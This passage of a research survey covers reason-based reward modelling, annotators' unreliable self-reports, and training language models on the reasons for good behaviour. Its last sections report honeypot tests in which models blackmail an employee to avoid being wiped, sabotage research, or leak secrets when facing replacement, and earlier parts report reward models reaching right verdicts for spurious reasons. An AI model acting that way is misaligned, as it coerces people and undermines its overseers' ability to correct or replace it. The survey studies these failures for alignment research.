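The second row is the fairest baseline, because the single-task model was never trained on a large blue cube. With camera images, it preferred the wrong cube five times out of six. ReCouPLe-EC didn't always do best. In the four-task version with object data, the simple use of reasons scored higher on Pull (0.913 against 0.860).

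Removing the consistency loss while keeping the reason loss lowered average accuracy on the swapped colours from 0.872 to 0.726. This is the best evidence that the restriction matters more than simply having reasons.

Reasons on a quarter of the pairs were enough to reach 0.783 on Pick. Wording the reasons in sixteen ways, including "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", worked slightly better than using a single wording (0.867). Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised ReCouPLe-EC's score from 0.733 to 0.913, but raised the labels-only model's score less, from 0.573 to 0.693.

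### Transfer to a new task, and where the reasons came from

Since the same reason can apply to several tasks, a reward model might be able to apply it to a task without labels. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. They then tested the models on picking up and placing the puck without a wall. ReCouPLe-EC correctly predicted 66.3% of the preferences and ReCouPLe-IC 62.7%, compared with 54.7% for labels alone and 55.3% for the simple use of reasons. Both methods improved on the baselines but were still far from reliable, and the test had only 100 comparisons.

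Programs wrote all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, a program attached the same true sentence to every label. In the puck tasks, a program used the formula for the true reward to choose which component to cite, usually one that had given the winner a large advantage. If grip had contributed 2 points to the winner's lead and lifting 1 point, the program would have cited grip 73% of the time. The results show what a reward model can do with good reasons. Human annotators would sometimes give vague or mistaken ones, and a method that forces the reward to agree with the stated reason would learn those too.

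### Explanations by a model that knows the winner

Reasons written by people are also expensive. For *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared chatbot responses on five criteria and explained each judgement in writing. They took 12 minutes per comparison on average and earned about $25 an hour, or about $5 per comparison. A language model can write an explanation for a tiny fraction of that.

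Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, were early to try this. They told a model which of two responses had won, asked it to explain why, and added the explanation to the training data. Their loss for each comparison was the usual DPO loss plus

−γ log π(rationale | prompt, winner, loser),

where π is the language model in training and γ sets the weight of the extra term. The model thus learned to favour the winner and, separately, to write the explanation.

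On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 comparisons to beat the starting model 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Training with rationales needed 3,000, and its win rate later rose above 66%. It also produced responses less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO. When the researchers shuffled the rationales so that they no longer matched their comparisons, the resulting model lost to the original one 99% of the time.

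So the content of the rationales mattered, but this doesn't show that they were the right reasons. Nothing in the loss connects its two terms, so a model can favour the winner for its length and still write a good explanation about clarity. The responses may also have been shorter because the more general rationales often cited conciseness as a strength. Just and colleagues prove that rationales can reduce the number of comparisons needed, but one condition is that someone who knew the label could almost predict the rationale. Because a label has only two values, a dataset that met this condition would contain little more than two different rationales, and useful reasons vary more than that.

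### Checking that a rationale predicts the label

A model that is told which option won may write a rationale that has little to do with the choice, or even ignore the label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, checked for this when training a reward model for images. They showed a teacher model two images, the request and the human preference, and had it assess aspects such as faithfulness to the request and visual quality. They then gave the teacher its assessment without the preference and asked which image was better. They kept the assessment only if the answer matched the human choice, and about 72% passed. A smaller student model then learned to write such assessments without being shown the preference.

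The student picked the image people preferred in 64.2% of comparisons on a benchmark of generated images and 80.1% on a benchmark of edited images. A student that learned from the same teacher without the preferences or the check did so in 57.4% and 62.8%. This suggests that most of the benefit came from tying the assessments to human choices, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of showing the label from the effect of the check.

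An assessment could pass this check even if its explanation was poor, because it also includes scores for both images and a winner on each aspect. A reason can also predict a label without being the reason anyone chose that label, which was also a limit of the written principles that Findeis and colleagues derived from labels. *RationalRewards* acknowledges this and defines a valid rationale as one with enough information to predict the preference.

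### Reward models that write an assessment first

The *RationalRewards* student is a *generative reward model*, which writes an assessment and then gives a verdict or a score. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on preference labels. The model writes several assessments of the same pair, and training makes those that end in the correct verdict more likely. The quality of the reasoning doesn't directly affect the training reward. With only two options, even a worthless reason leads to the correct verdict half the time.

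*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons for their verdicts with human reasons from HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators explained their choices. GPT-5 divided each human explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven points. Each of 19 models then listed five reasons before giving its verdict, and another model counted how many of the human points those reasons covered. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague reason couldn't get credit for several.

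In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, within a limit of 100. Response B beat response A, and the human expert made four points:

- A never mentioned the game's name.
- A used hashtags.
- A exceeded 100 characters.
- B left out the idea of playing in advance, which the user had asked for.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked B. o3 checked the lengths, identified the missing name, and covered three of the four points. o3-mini covered none of them. It cited B's emoji, clear labels, and "Under 100 Characters" heading as strengths, without checking whether the heading was true.

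Across the whole test, the best models covered only about 40% of the human points. Two careful people could also give different reasons for the same choice, so this figure may overstate the models' shortcomings. The gap between models is more informative. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but covered little more than half as many points. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that hides its goals during training, and there is no evidence here that o3-mini was hiding anything.

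Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of human points that one model covered fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, so the model seemed to be choosing a response first and then praising it.

### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so a wrong verdict earns zero regardless of the reasons. The reward for the reasons is average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match the person's come earlier in the model's list. Suppose the person gave three reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56. If the matches had come third and fourth, it would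 be (1/3 + 2/4) / 3 = 0.28.

This raised the share of human points the model covered to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, with reasons from other people, the share rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, which means much of what the model had learned was specific to HelpSteer3. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts stopped agreeing with its own assessments, so a model can learn to write the reasons people would write without using them to reach its verdicts.

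The reasons did seem to improve the chatbot. It scored 69.1% on a creative writing benchmark when trained with this reward model, compared with 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only version. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (*R-Align*, 2026) reached similar conclusions with a looser test. They counted a correct verdict as *spuriously* correct if the model's assessment missed the main reason in a reference explanation. The reward model RRM-32B and the general model Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The researchers also trained a chatbot with each as the reward model. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse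 even as its reward rose.

Verdict-only training raised Qwen3-14B's rate of spurious verdicts to 46.9%. Rewarding the model only when both its verdict and its reason were correct lowered the rate to 29.2%. Chatbots trained with these two versions averaged 59.4 and 61.7, respectively, on eight benchmarks. Using the original Qwen3-14B instead gave 59.1, so verdict-only training improved the average by only 0.3 points.

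Across the reward models in the study, the share of judgements with both a correct verdict and a correct reason correlated at 0.95 with the chatbots' later performance, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.37. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and RRM-32B's failure may account for much of the result.

The reference explanations also need some caution. Gemini 3 Pro combined the human comments in HelpSteer3 into a single explanation, and for the other datasets it wrote one from the label alone. It also judged whether assessments matched. Gemini was also one of the models tested, and it had the lowest spurious rate on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%. Some of that must be agreement with itself, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had low rates (about 12%) when they reasoned at length. For label-only datasets, training on these references teaches a reward model Gemini's reasons,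 much as Crome does.

### Judging a reason without a reference

A reason can be good without resembling the one a person gave. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore score each assessment on whether its claims are true and follow from one another, whether it covers the important differences between the responses, and whether its claims are enough to support the verdict.

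The last score uses the worst case for anything the assessment leaves out. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, and each is rated from −1 (response B is much better) to 1 (response A is much better). An assessment shows that A leads on accuracy by at least 0.5 but doesn't mention clarity. In the worst case, B is much clearer, so the support for A is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05. If the assessment also shows that both are equally clear, the support rises to 0.35.

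Sun and colleagues use these scores to build training pairs in which both assessments give the same correct verdict but one supports it with better reasoning. With the same underlying data, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 76.2% on one reward model benchmark and 52.0% on a harder one, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% for a version trained on verdicts alone. Its verdicts also changed less often when the two responses appeared in the opposite order.

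Like Crome, this approach does not attempt to recover the annotators' reasons. It also can't assume that a good argument leads to a verdict people share. *PRIMEAPE* tested twelve models as judges on 2,205 comparisons in seven languages, with human preferences and reasons for each criterion. Asking the judges for rationales did not consistently bring their verdicts closer to the human ones. When rationales were required, every judge was less accurate when judging each criterion separately than when judging all five together. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges could give rationales consistent with their verdicts even when people had rejected those verdicts. A developer can discard such cases during training by comparing the verdict with a human label, but there is no label when the reward model scores a chatbot's new responses. A consistent argument is then poor evidence that people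 would agree.

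## Whether annotators' stated reasons are their real reasons

A program wrote the reasons in the ReCouPLe experiments, so they were always true. An annotator's written reason shows what caused a choice only if the annotator knows what influenced them, reports it, and had a stable enough preference to explain. Annotators may not realise that a link swayed them, may realise it but not say so, or may have picked more or less at random and then come up with a reason.

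### Explaining a choice between identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the classic evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices. In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 people judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In another survey, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also tended to favor those on the right.

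Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging what could plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. A stocking's knit is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. On this account, people's reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

They also describe an experiment in which participants read a job application and rated the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants then reported how each fact had influenced each rating. For intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the facts' actual effects. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Observers who had only a short description of each fact guessed how it would influence them, and their guesses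 closely matched the participants' reports on all four qualities (correlations of 0.77 to 0.99), even where the reports were wrong.

Each of those correlations is imprecise because it rests on only five facts. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that participants did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Some reports may also have been partly right, since a shopper who mentioned sheerness could have liked the sheerness of every pair and let position break the tie.

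*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stockings experiment tests knowledge of what caused a decision, while introspection is about the decision process itself. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what caused an annotator's choice.

### When people describe their own choices well

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when the choices were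 between films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes.

Other participants saw one person's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. Their correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The people who made the choices therefore knew something they could not have learned from general knowledge or from watching their own behaviour.

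This is compatible with the stockings result. The questionnaire covered only the nine attributes listed for each home, so a participant who favoured whichever home appeared on the right could not report it. The shoppers would have had to name a cause that nobody had listed and that they considered absurd. Annotators can probably say whether they care more about accuracy or brevity, but they are likely to leave out the invented link or the confident tone, the causes developers most need to find.

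### Explaining a choice that somebody never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted what participants said afterwards. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

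The explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Participants sometimes cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. At other times they cited a feature of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, although the face in front of them wasn't smiling.

How often people detect a swap depends on what is swapped. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of those between sad faces.

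The main criticism is that people notice swaps and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped 8 of their 30 choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the manipulation, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not report. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with it and given reasons for a picture they hadn't chosen.

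The evidence was weaker with faces. In a second experiment, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, although their pupils had again widened at unreported swaps. A wider pupil shows that the person registered something, but they may not have been able to say what.

An annotator who knowingly makes up a reason and one who believes a false one can leave the same sentence in the dataset, but the two cases call for different remedies. Annotators who notice a problem but keep quiet might say so if the form had a button for "this isn't what I chose" or accepted "I don't know why" as an answer.

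### The same trick with chatbot responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with preference data. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and they had to justify the choice. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

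One participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. They chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for "specific and accurate information".

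Most explanations were less striking. Language models sorted them by content, and a manual check followed.

| Content of the explanation | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the response is the wrong one | 9% |
| Describes the response the participant had chosen | 34.5% |
| Describes the response on the page | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

The headline figure is fairly precise despite the small sample. Its published 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% was calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent, although 11 people made all 18 detections. Accounting for repeat detections by the same person would widen the interval by only a point or two on each side. But 50 people are too few to compare kinds of annotator, and professionals who see both responses throughout might detect more swaps.

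Failing to notice the swap is also weaker evidence than it seems. The page displayed one response with no letter beside it, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. A participant can choose for a good reason and soon forget the text. Some may have taken the question to mean "what is good about this response?" and answered that. Nine participants who reported no swap during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, which fits the account of Grassi and colleagues.

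Above all, each swap came after the choice. Wu treats an unreported swap as a corrupted training signal, but the participant's original choice could still have been correct and well founded. Real annotation platforms don't swap the responses between the choice and the explanation.

The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what caused a choice. In 21% of cases, people used details from the wrong text to defend a choice they had not made. The explanations for unreported swaps did not differ from genuine ones in length or timing, so a developer could not use either to filter them out.

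### Model judges and reversed labels

Wu gave a similar test to fifteen language models, none of them among the strongest available now. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

The models could reread their first answers, so this mainly tested whether they used the transcript. When the first answer contained only a letter, four of the fifteen models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still caught nearly every error. Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the user said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave way 91% of the time.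 A model judge's reasons can therefore change with what the user appears to want, even if the model has an accurate record of its earlier choice.

Another experiment, by Wu, measured the damage from wrong labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF with a random share of the labels reversed. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of winning and losing responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, while for a larger model it halved at 33%. Accuracy fell much less, dropping only 4.5 points for the small model with 30% of the labels reversed.

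Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a response would win with probability p and a share s of labels is reversed at random, it wins in the data with probability

s + (1 − 2s)p.

For p = 95% and s = 16%, the result is 81%. In a Bradley-Terry model, the score difference falls from 2.9 to 1.4, but the better response is still ahead. Random errors shrink the gap without changing the order until half the labels are wrong, when no information remains. At that point, using the reward model to pick the best of several responses was no better than picking at random, but the model still tended to rank responses by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

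Errors did far more harm when they were concentrated in close comparisons. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu argues that unstable choices would fall mainly on close pairs. But an annotator with no preference would pick at random and get only about half of those labels "wrong", while this experiment reversed all of them. Neither this experiment nor the swapping experiment measured how many real labels are wrong.

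### Whether there was a preference to explain

Even an honest and self-aware annotator can't give the reason for a preference that doesn't exist. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the authors argue that developers should check for this before they combine people's answers. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other things that an annotation can record:

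- a *non-attitude*, where the annotator has no opinion but answers anyway
- a *constructed preference*, which the annotator forms on the spot from whatever is salient
- a *measurement artefact*, such as a misread task.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw some of their evidence from PRISM, where people sometimes rated the same response to the same prompt more than once on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. Among all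 the similar pairs they examined in PRISM, about 20% differed by at least 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of differently worded requests for the same thing in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. About 71% were within 15 points of each other, and 17% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the team acknowledges that others might disagree.

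When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, so inconsistency does not simply average out. The effect is large, but it doesn't show which verdicts were better, because someone who gave every prompt the maximum rating would be perfectly consistent. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

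They propose four checks on each annotator:

- Repeat some items later, to see whether the answers are stable over time.
- Reword some items without changing their meaning.
- Present some pairs of responses in the opposite order.
- Compare answers to different items that concern the same value.

A full set would be expensive, but they suggest that repeating even 5% of items would give partial information.

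Such checks need careful interpretation. A Bradley-Terry model already includes some inconsistency in people's choices. If an annotator picks response A with probability 0.73, two independent choices will agree only 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time, even though the annotator leans towards A. Ratings can also drift by 15 points without changing which of two responses is rated higher.

The checks also can't detect an unwanted cause that affects an annotator's choices consistently. An annotator who is always swayed by official-looking links would pass all four. So would one who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer meant "informative", a limit that Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

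Choice-blindness research gives some evidence that preferences are stable until someone interferes with them. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with 40 people and then showed them the same pairs again. Without a swap, people chose the same face 93% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57% of the time, and only 44% if they had not noticed the swap. People may have missed swaps more often when their preference was weak to begin with, but that doesn't explain the overall drop from 93% to 57%, because the researchers assigned the swaps at random. People seem to have liked a face more after believing they had chosen it and explaining why.

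Preferences between chatbot responses may well be weaker than preferences between faces. Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. The participants and the original annotators were different people, so the low agreement could reflect differences in taste as well as the absence of any preference.

### Asking for reasons earlier

Researchers could address these worries by asking annotators for reasons before or during the choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought delay was perhaps the main thing that makes reports less accurate. They also allowed that people might report more accurately if researchers interrupted them mid-decision or coached them to pay attention. But their participants often answered within seconds and were still wrong, so a shorter delay is unlikely to be enough.

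Wu recommends having annotators state their criteria before they commit to a choice, but did not test this. Morris and colleagues told participants from the start to pay attention to how they chose, which may have helped them, but they had no comparison group without that instruction. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* describes how to test attention training by checking whether it brings people's stated weights closer to the weights inferred from their choices. The same measure could be used to compare annotators who give reasons before, during and after choosing.

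Asking annotators for their reasons before they choose may also change the choice. An annotator who has just written "accuracy matters most" may start checking facts, which makes the stated reason a real cause and probably improves the label. Basu and colleagues' small pilot with simulated cars gave some support for this. But these annotators no longer show what would have influenced them if they hadn't been asked, so their reasons can't explain labels that a developer has already collected.

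### Checking a reason against other choices

Reasons that annotators have already given are easier to test if the same person has made many choices. Morris and colleagues compare what a person claims to value with the values inferred from that person's choices. This comparison is better evidence about what caused the choices than the 60.4% match that Movva and colleagues found between explanations and active features.

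In the passport example, the annotator chose the response with the invented link and said it was more thorough. A developer could show this annotator 40 pairs of equally thorough responses, with a link in only one response of each pair. If links made no difference, the annotator would choose the linked response about 20 times, give or take three. Choosing it 30 times would be good evidence that links matter to this annotator, whatever reasons the annotator wrote down. A second set of pairs, without links, could vary in thoroughness to test the reason the annotator gave.

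This kind of check requires many choices from each annotator. Morris and colleagues used 100 per person to estimate nine weights, and many annotators don't judge that many suitable pairs. The features also have to vary separately across those pairs. Even then, the result describes the annotator's general tendencies. Someone who usually favors responses with links may still have chosen a particular response for its thoroughness.

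The comparison can detect only causes that someone thought to vary, so developers could search automatically for candidate features, including ones that annotators never mention.

### Reasons that did not cause the choice

Some stated reasons didn't cause the annotator's choice, but they may still be useful for training. If an annotator preferred a response for its links but said "it was more thorough", the stated reason may be the better training target, because developers don't want a chatbot that invents links. The job-application experiment offers some support for this view. Participants' reports agreed closely with observers' guesses, which suggests that people explain their choices by shared ideas of what *ought* to matter. Those ideas are a poor guide to causes but may be a fair guide to the standards people endorse. Wang and colleagues' result is also consistent with this view. Their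 chatbot wrote better after they rewarded their reward model for matching human reasons, and the improvement didn't depend on those reasons having caused anyone's choice.

The stated reason remains attached to a label that had a different cause. The response with the link was not more thorough, but a method like ReCouPLe, which requires the stated reason to account for the label, would push the reward model to detect thoroughness in it. Since the link is the most obvious difference between the responses, the model could learn that links are a form of thoroughness. The annotator's honest mistake would then strengthen the unwanted preference that the stated reason was supposed to remove.

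Developers could avoid this by asking annotators to treat their stated reason as a standard and apply it again. An annotator who wrote that thoroughness matters would see both responses again, perhaps with a note that the link doesn't work, and could change the label. A changed label would match the stated reason, and an annotator who kept the original label might have another reason to add.

No experiment in this literature tests that procedure on preference data. In the 2013 face experiment, people grew to like faces that they had wrongly been told they chose. An annotator who has just defended a response may likewise become attached to it and confirm their first judgment on the second look. A different annotator could apply the written standard without knowing which response won. This would reduce the risk, but the label would no longer be one person's preference.

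## Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour

Developers use a reward model to train an assistant, and the assistant's training is ambiguous in the same way, because the behaviour they approve of usually fits more than one reason. An assistant that has learned not to blackmail people may have learned that blackmail harms them, that its developers forbid it, or just that it should decline whenever an email mentions an affair. These lessons produce the same responses in training but may produce different ones in a new situation.

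Developers can try to reduce the ambiguity by giving the model a reason along with the behaviour. These reasons come from the developers rather than the annotators, and a language model usually writes them out. They are normative reasons, in the sense introduced earlier, so they can't explain why any response won a comparison, but they may change what a model learns from it.

### Good responses with and without ethical reasoning

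Anthropic tests its models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model can read a company's email and discovers that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 using three honeypots, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude wrote tens of thousands of similar scenarios for training, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option, then fine-tuned the model to imitate them.

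They also made a second version of the data, generating the responses with an added instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The most effective instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, admits uncertainty and strongly opposes deception. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond that way without being told to.

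| Training data | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Responses that avoid the unethical option | 15% |
| Responses that avoid it and reason about ethics | about 3% |

The 15% is surprisingly high, since every training example showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like the ones in the test. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. Selecting responses with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this reward model was bad at identifying good behaviour in such situations.

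However, the two versions also differed in how the assistant behaved. In a published example from the first version, an assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity, so this version contained some ethical reasoning too. In an example from the second, the assistant also plans to document the problem, object openly to an unfair decision and go through the proper channels. The model may have learned from this better conduct as well as from the fuller reasoning. The reasoning in both versions appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking.

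### A small set of advice conversations

Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the test result without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

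Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a dataset in which the *user* faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more than 10% of the network without human approval. The assistant explains what is at stake on both sides, declines to pick a number, and suggests who should help decide. Nobody threatens the assistant, and it has no opportunity to do anything drastic.

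Training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test had reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced it by as much. The model trained on the conversations also did best on overall misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment.

To write each conversation, Claude drafted and revised a user's message, then answered it after being told to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. It then reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Leaving out this last rewrite raised misbehaviour to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training, while leaving out the revision of the user's message raised it only to 2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

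The variety of dilemmas therefore can't explain much of the improvement, because the dilemmas were still varied when the rewrite was missing. But the rewrite could improve the advice as well as the reasons for it. To measure the effect of the reasons, researchers would need a version that changes the reasons but keeps the advice the same.

### Explaining a specification before the demonstrations

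Developers can also teach a model the reasons for good behaviour before showing it examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns from synthetic documents about its specification, a text that sets out how it should behave and why. The model then learns from example conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

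In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, for American things, or for cream cheese itself. The researchers first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

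No demonstration separated affordability from Americanness, just as no comparison in the box problem separated size from colour. Unlike in the box problem, the missing information had to come from the documents.

The researchers also ran a more realistic test, in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to leak company secrets or endanger an employee. The specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges without tools.

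| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. That method trains a model to reason in writing about its safety rules before it answers, and removes the text of the rules from the prompt during training. Li and colleagues copied the imitation stage but not the reinforcement learning that follows it, so the table doesn't show how well OpenAI's full method would do.

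The documents helped most when there were few demonstrations. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. A harder test might still show a difference.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit in Anthropic's models. Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the advantage of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm.

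### Replications and a few conflicting examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They point out that documents praising affordability might make a model favour cheap things whether or not it ever learns about cheese. If the documents change how a model *interprets* the cheese conversations, they should have a larger effect with those conversations than without them. The quantity to check is

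[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)],

where T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose a model picks the affordable option 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with cheese alone, 60% with documents alone and 75% with both. The documents then add 20 points with the cheese conversations and 10 points without them, and the difference of 10 points is the part that depends on interpretation.

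Six models and two values gave twelve such differences, of which six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. Llama had the largest effect for American values (0.16) but none for affordability (−0.04, within the range of chance). Li and colleagues had also found that documents alone worked less well than documents with cheese, but the effect seems small and unreliable at this scale. The replication also had weaknesses, since Baines and colleagues trained each model once and could not obtain all of the original data and scoring code.

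The email-agent result held up much better. When Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released, misbehaviour was 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3. They then replaced some demonstrations with responses that violated the specification. Replacing 2% raised Qwen2.5's misbehaviour from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had skipped the documents. With 20% replaced, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 67% of the time, about as often as before any alignment training. At every share tested, models that had learned from the documents misbehaved less than models that had skipped them, so the documents reduced the effect of the conflicting demonstrations but didn't prevent it.

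A third experiment used an invented world so that the models would have no existing biases about it. Each model had to assign crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation rules, and another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew to maximise profit. The 8,192 demonstrations fitted both motives. On new cases where the motives conflicted, the model given the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model given the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

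Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had learned from 190 million tokens of documents. But in conversation, it explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

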